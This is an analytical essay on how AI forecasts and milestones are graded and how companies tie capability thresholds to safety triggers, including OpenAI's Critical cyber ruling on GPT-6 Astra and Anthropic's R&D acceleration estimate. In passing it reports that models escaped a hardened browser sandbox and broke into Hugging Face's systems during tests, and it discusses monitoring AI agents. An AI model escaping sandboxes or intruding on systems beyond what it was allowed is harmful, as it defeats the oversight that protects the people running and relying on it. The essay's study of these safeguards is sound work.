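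A reader of the raw scores had the impression that the nine volunteers disagreed more with each other than the Youtopia raters did on the 33 statements that two people had rated. Armstrong measured agreement in 2020, when 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single prediction averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if all the raters agreed, 1.4 if their ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if they were split evenly between 1 and 5. All 34 agreed on only five predictions, which they marked false. They disagreed most over the claim that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue", which is hard to judge without defining "rarely".

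Kurzweil isn't unusual in rating himself highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports that he judged 66% of his own forecasts correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. The AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report also graded themselves, with less flattering results, and explained their verdicts in enough detail for readers to dispute them. Self-grading can therefore be a good first assessment, but its headline figures shouldn't be compared with those from independent judges.

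### Milestones that developers declare met

AI companies' conflict of interest is harder to deal with than Kurzweil's, because they also control most of the evidence. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal Altman had set for that month, an "automated research intern." OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

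The announcement can be consistent with that figure, because the definition allows human direction. But answering a question about the goal is very different from repairing the agent's code. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60, but a person had to step in on 35 of those 60. The success rate is 60% with help and 25% without it. Both figures are accurate, but the second is better evidence of whether the system resembles an intern or a tool.

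Outsiders can check when OpenAI made the announcement and whether it changed its definition after setting the goal. They can also try the same type of task on a public version of the system, though a model that works well with OpenAI's internal software may do worse elsewhere. To verify the claim itself, they would need a list of all attempted tasks, including failures, along with OpenAI's method for estimating how long the tasks would take a person and a log of every intervention. OpenAI could show these records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish a verdict on a random sample.

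In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Claude has no salary at stake, but a model's ratings may reflect its developer's assumptions about what "leads" means, or may be too high for work that resembles its own.

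The low February figure is a partial check on the rater's accuracy. Suppose Claude really led 18% of the work in August and the rater wrongly counted a tenth of the rest. The reported share would be about 26%. The same error rate in February would have produced a share of about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, and the reported figure was lower than that, so a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise. A change of rating model could partly explain it, as could growth in borderline work where a person and Claude share the decisions.

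Anthropic could test both possibilities by having one fixed model rate work from February and August, shuffled and with the dates removed. Outside researchers could then rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. These researchers should also know whether the 26% is a share of projects, hours or something else. If Claude leads many short tasks and people lead a few long ones, Claude's share of tasks will be much higher than its share of hours.

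### Can a language model do the grading?

A tracker with hundreds of forecasts takes more work than most volunteers will do, so the person running it may use a language model. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. In a separate review of 149 of the system's questions, about 75% were acceptable, 17% had milder problems and 8% were bad enough to reject outright.

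The system resolved 1,499 questions, 436 as yes, 1,058 as no and five as annulled. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 and found four errors. One yes should have been no, one no should have been yes, and two questions should have been annulled. After allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

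That is a good result for routine questions, but it is less reassuring for AI milestones. About 70% of the answers were no, so a program that always answered no would also have been right most of the time. In the sample of 100, the expert found three questions that needed annulment, and the system had caught only one. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. A language model that rarely flags questions with no fair answer will do worst on disputes like the one over Python. The check also relied on one person, whose mistakes would be counted as the system's.

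A few wrong verdicts can distort a forecaster's record. If she gave an event a 95% chance and it happened, her Brier score for that forecast should be 0.0025. If the grader wrongly records that it didn't happen, her score becomes 0.90. If the grader makes that mistake on one of twenty such forecasts, her average score is about 0.05, roughly twenty times what it should be.

Using two language models catches fewer errors than one might expect, because both may rely on the same mistaken article. If each is wrong on 5% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question only 0.25% of the time. With a shared source, that figure can rise to nearly 5%, and the models' agreement will make the error look well supported. An error can also gain false support as it is copied. For example, an AI-assisted tracker gets a date wrong, a news summary repeats it, and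 the next model finds the same date in two sources. The misleading "Resolved N/A" header on copies of Manifold's olympiad market could easily start such a chain. The grader should therefore trace each verdict to the original leaderboard, paper or announcement, and count the original and its copies as one source.

Late information causes a different kind of error. Suppose a question asks whether any model will score 90% on a test by the end of 2026. A language model that resolves it in March 2027 may find an undated leaderboard with a score of 92% and answer yes, although the developer didn't release the model with that score until February 2027. Excluding all pages published after the deadline would discard useful evidence, because a paper from February can be the best evidence of what a model did in December. The grader needs proof of when the event happened, and should cite a dated page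 instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Human judges also have to watch for achievements that came after the cut-off date. When a reader pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good school essay, Levermore declined to count it because Microsoft hadn't released it by his cut-off date in February 2023. Counting it would have brought the number of milestones met to 11 and raised the researchers' Brier score to 0.24.

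### A procedure for two graders

The following procedure takes the useful parts of these cases and is cheap enough for a small tracker.

1. Before the deadline, the tracker's keeper fixes the list of claims, splits compound predictions and names the graders. Each grader declares any money, job or public position that depends on the answer.
2. The keeper removes the forecasters' names where possible, shuffles the claims and mixes in forecasts by other people. A commenter on the Kurzweil assessment suggested a 1998 book by a self-described psychic as a comparison. If his predictions did as well under the same rules, the rules would be too lenient.
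3. Two graders work separately. For each claim they choose met, not met or cannot decide, write a sentence or two of reasons, and save a copy of the evidence. One of them may be a language model, preferably not made by a company whose milestone is in question.
4. The keeper measures their agreement before they discuss anything.
5. A third person decides the claims on which they differ. The forecaster may submit evidence but has no vote.
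6. The keeper publishes every verdict with its reasons and allows a month for appeals, which somebody who took no part in the first decision should hear.

Hiding a forecast's source from graders will often fail, since anyone who follows AI will recognise a sentence from *AI 2027*. Shuffling claims from different forecasters still helps, because a grader who has just marked nine of one forecaster's claims as correct may be generous about the tenth.

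Simple percentages overstate agreement when most verdicts are the same. Suppose two graders each mark 80% of the claims as not met. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the graders agree on 84% of the claims, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa usually means the claims need clearer wording. The keeper should publish kappa next to the hit rate.

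If all three people have an independent 5% chance of error on a yes/no claim, this procedure leaves about 0.7% of the verdicts wrong. It does much less to catch a misreading that all three share, so appeals matter. An appeal should cite a fact that the graders missed or evidence of what the wording meant before the outcome was known. The objection about *StarCraft II* would qualify because it cited evidence that the AI hadn't beaten the best players. Kurzweil's argument that a prediction was only a few years late would not qualify unless the original forecast had allowed for a delay. When an appeal succeeds, the keeper should leave the old verdict visible and show the score under each verdict.

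## How are milestones turned into triggers for action?

A wrong verdict on a forecast usually affects little more than somebody's score. But if a company wrongly decides that its new model can't break into well-defended computers, it may release the model without necessary protections. Some companies therefore use triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that should lead to a stated action.

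J. Marsh's forecast gave a 60% chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2027. A trigger for the same milestone needs no probability or deadline, but it does need five other things:

- an observation, such as METR's estimate of the 80% horizon;
- a threshold, here 40 hours;
- a schedule of checks, such as every new model before staff start using it, and at least every three months;
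- a responsible person, such as the head of security, with a named deputy;
- a stated action, such as moving the model to an isolated network within 14 days.

A trigger can be worth having even if everyone agrees that the event is unlikely. Two people can also agree on what to do if an event happens, even if one gives it a 5% chance and the other 60%.

### From warning signs to if-then commitments

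In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for human-level AI. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no single AI result to have this effect, and he expected experts to still disagree shortly before human-level AI arrived. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed looking for "canaries", early capabilities that many later ones depend on, as warnings of transformative AI. People can watch for canaries without agreeing on what to do when one appears.

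Holden Karnofsky tied warning signs to responses in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under the general form in his follow-up that December (Karnofsky, 2024), if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. He argued that people could adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether major risks were near. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also credits METR, Christiano and the British government with the idea. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks of this type when Karnofsky wrote.

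*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should also honour the commitments they would have written in 2020. One example is a commitment to pause if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. The essay claims that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause. It fairly warns that people get used to each warning sign as it arrives. But its author chose the list after seeing the results, and nobody can establish what a company would have signed in 2020. A cautious company might have rejected "what looks like" deception as a trigger, because such a low threshold would cause too many false alarms.

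### How far below the danger should the threshold be?

Suppose a company believes that a model with an 80% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, would be dangerous without new safeguards. If horizons double every four months and the company checks every six, a model just under the company's threshold for action in January could have a successor at 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the threshold in July. To keep that successor below 160 hours, the threshold can't be higher than about 57 hours.

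The company also needs time to respond. If the safeguards take two months to build, the horizon can grow fourfold before they are ready, and the threshold falls to 40 hours. In general, the threshold is the danger level divided by 2^((c + r)/d), where c is the time between checks, r is the response time, and d is the doubling time.

| Time between checks | Time to respond | Possible growth | Highest safe threshold |
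|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 1.7 times | 95 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.4 times | 67 hours |
| 6 months | None | 2.8 times | 57 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 times | 40 hours |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 times | 20 hours |

Frequent checks and prepared safeguards thus let a company set a higher threshold without taking more risk. But the calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every three months instead of four, a company with the 40-hour threshold could face a horizon of about 250 hours before its safeguards were ready. If measurement error means the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the company should halve the threshold again, to 20 hours.

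A low threshold triggers the alarm earlier, so a company that responds by stopping work loses more time. With a threshold of 40 hours, a check every six months and a two-month response, the safeguards will be ready up to six months before the danger, and three months before it on average. A company whose rivals are only a few months behind will consider losing those three months serious.

Tests will also flag some models that aren't dangerous. Suppose five of every hundred models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It will flag 14 models, of which only four or five are dangerous. Stopping work on all 14 could still be worthwhile. If a halt costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage when the model is dangerous, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 2%, and here that probability is about a third. But the company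 pays for the halt while the benefit goes mostly to other people, so it has a reason to want a higher threshold than the public would.

One solution is to set two thresholds. At the lower one, the company takes a small step, such as running more tests or adding monitoring, and it stops work only at the higher one. A false alarm at the lower threshold then causes little disruption, and if the alarm is real, the company has already started on its safeguards.

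### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

OpenAI has one of the oldest policies with such triggers. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

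On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

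Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

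OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored, and many research projects were still waiting in mid-August to move to safer systems. The company also followed the two-threshold approach by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level, rather than waiting for proof. The framework required extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI added them.

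It is much less clear that the instruction to halt ever took effect. Until September 1, Astra was only a *possible* Critical model, so OpenAI could argue that the instruction didn't apply yet. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it also declared the safeguards good enough, so there was no longer a reason to halt. A company that chooses when to declare a model Critical can always wait until it is ready to declare the safeguards good enough too. A stricter rule would start the halt when the company can't rule out that the model is Critical, and end it only after someone outside the company has tested the safeguards.

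OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting it. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, so the new rules seem to have come after the model they were meant for. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February. The two levels were reached less than seven months apart, which is time for about one policy review at a company that does two a year.

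An outsider could have argued that Astra met the definition but couldn't have settled the matter. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath, and that it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws while solving an internal test built from 20 recent vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence of skill, but the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" rather than a fixed score. An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A trigger that an outsider could check might require working attacks on three of five named systems, carried out by an independent tester.

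An earlier dispute shows why the wording matters. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported an accusation that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI rejected the claim. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. But the explanation beside that list refers to models that can also act for long periods without direction, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether a model without that ability needs the safeguards. If a state can fine a company for breaking its published commitments, such a disagreement could go to court.

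### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. In September 2026 the company judged that it had not met this threshold. The threshold is separate from the company's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads.

The calculation begins with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. A grader works out how fast the index rose in an earlier period and how fast it has risen since, then divides the second rate by the first. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. The grader then has to estimate how much of the acceleration comes from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

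METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic making its own estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.72 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold of 2. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to meet the threshold. At the top of METR's interval, AI's part would be about 2.4, so the threshold may already have been met.

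Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold has probably been crossed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it "has already been crossed". Conclusions may differ because a reader can compare the threshold with either the total acceleration or only the part caused by AI.

The result also depends on which models a grader includes. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it added models that Anthropic had not released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The result depends on the earlier comparison period too. METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may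 have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, up to 12 times, but METR treated these as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's work can speed up far more than the company's progress.

A threshold at a speedup factor of exactly 2 encourages a company to report only whether its estimate is above or below 2, instead of the estimate itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall.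 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing the estimate with its interval would have been better still.

METR had enough access to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but its readers don't have the evidence to check that judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a good reason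 to hide what caused the acceleration, but a much weaker reason to hide how the total acceleration compares with the threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

OpenAI's framework sets a much higher bar for the same kind of event. Its self-improvement category becomes Critical if an AI works as a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. OpenAI acknowledges that the second test is a lagging indicator. If the speedup has to last four months, for example, the company will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the test. By METR's estimate, Anthropic could be at its own threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

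### A pledge to pause, and a pause without one

Anthropic pledged in its earlier policies to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

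Critics replied that the new policy allows the company to continue when competition is close, which is when a pledge is needed most. They also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no point at which anyone has to act. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which supports the first objection. If a significant lead means more than that, the condition for pausing will rarely hold. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether it holds, because they can't see either company's unreleased models.

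OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, but with conditions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements as long as it announces the change, remains more protective than the other developer, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk by doing so. Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI announced the change.

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, Amodei announced that the company would slow down anyway. It would begin the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The plan has a stated action and a date but no threshold, because the public doesn't know what would satisfy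 the company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which doesn't support the idea that investors always punish a delay, though one day's trading proves little.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He instead wants laws that apply to all the leading developers, so that none would have to stop alone. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes one of his proposals, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. An inspector inside the company could check its records to confirm that it had waited, but someone would first have to define "significantly more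 capable".

OpenAI made its own proposal at about the same time. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A shared threshold would need a shared set of unpublished texts and an independent body to run the test.

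### Triggers for changing a forecast

A forecaster can also use triggers to decide when to change her mind. The AI Futures Project bases its dates for the Automated Coder on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, so those are the indicators to watch. Such indicators are most useful if a forecaster writes down beforehand how much each possible result would change her forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028. She also expects the best 80% time horizon to pass a certain level by the end of 2027, with a probability of 80% if the coder is going to exist by the end of 2028 and 30% if it isn't. Her overall chance of seeing the time horizon pass that level is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. If it does, her forecast for the coder should rise to 0.32/0.50, or 64%. If it doesn't, her forecast should fall to 0.08/0.50, or 16%.

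A forecaster needs a sharp threshold less than a company does. A company must either release a model or hold it back, but a forecaster can raise her probability from 40% to 47% after a result slightly better than she expected. False alarms also do her little harm, because she can lower the probability again the next month.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found a larger speedup than some forecasters had expected. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The post puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the AI Futures Project had judged events overall to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A forecaster who waits to see both figures can choose the one that suits her, so she should decide in advance how much weight to give each indicator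 and which version of it to use. For example, METR gave two figures for the speedup at Anthropic, and she could have moved her forecast a little based on the 1.4, which includes other companies' models, or a lot based on the 1.9.
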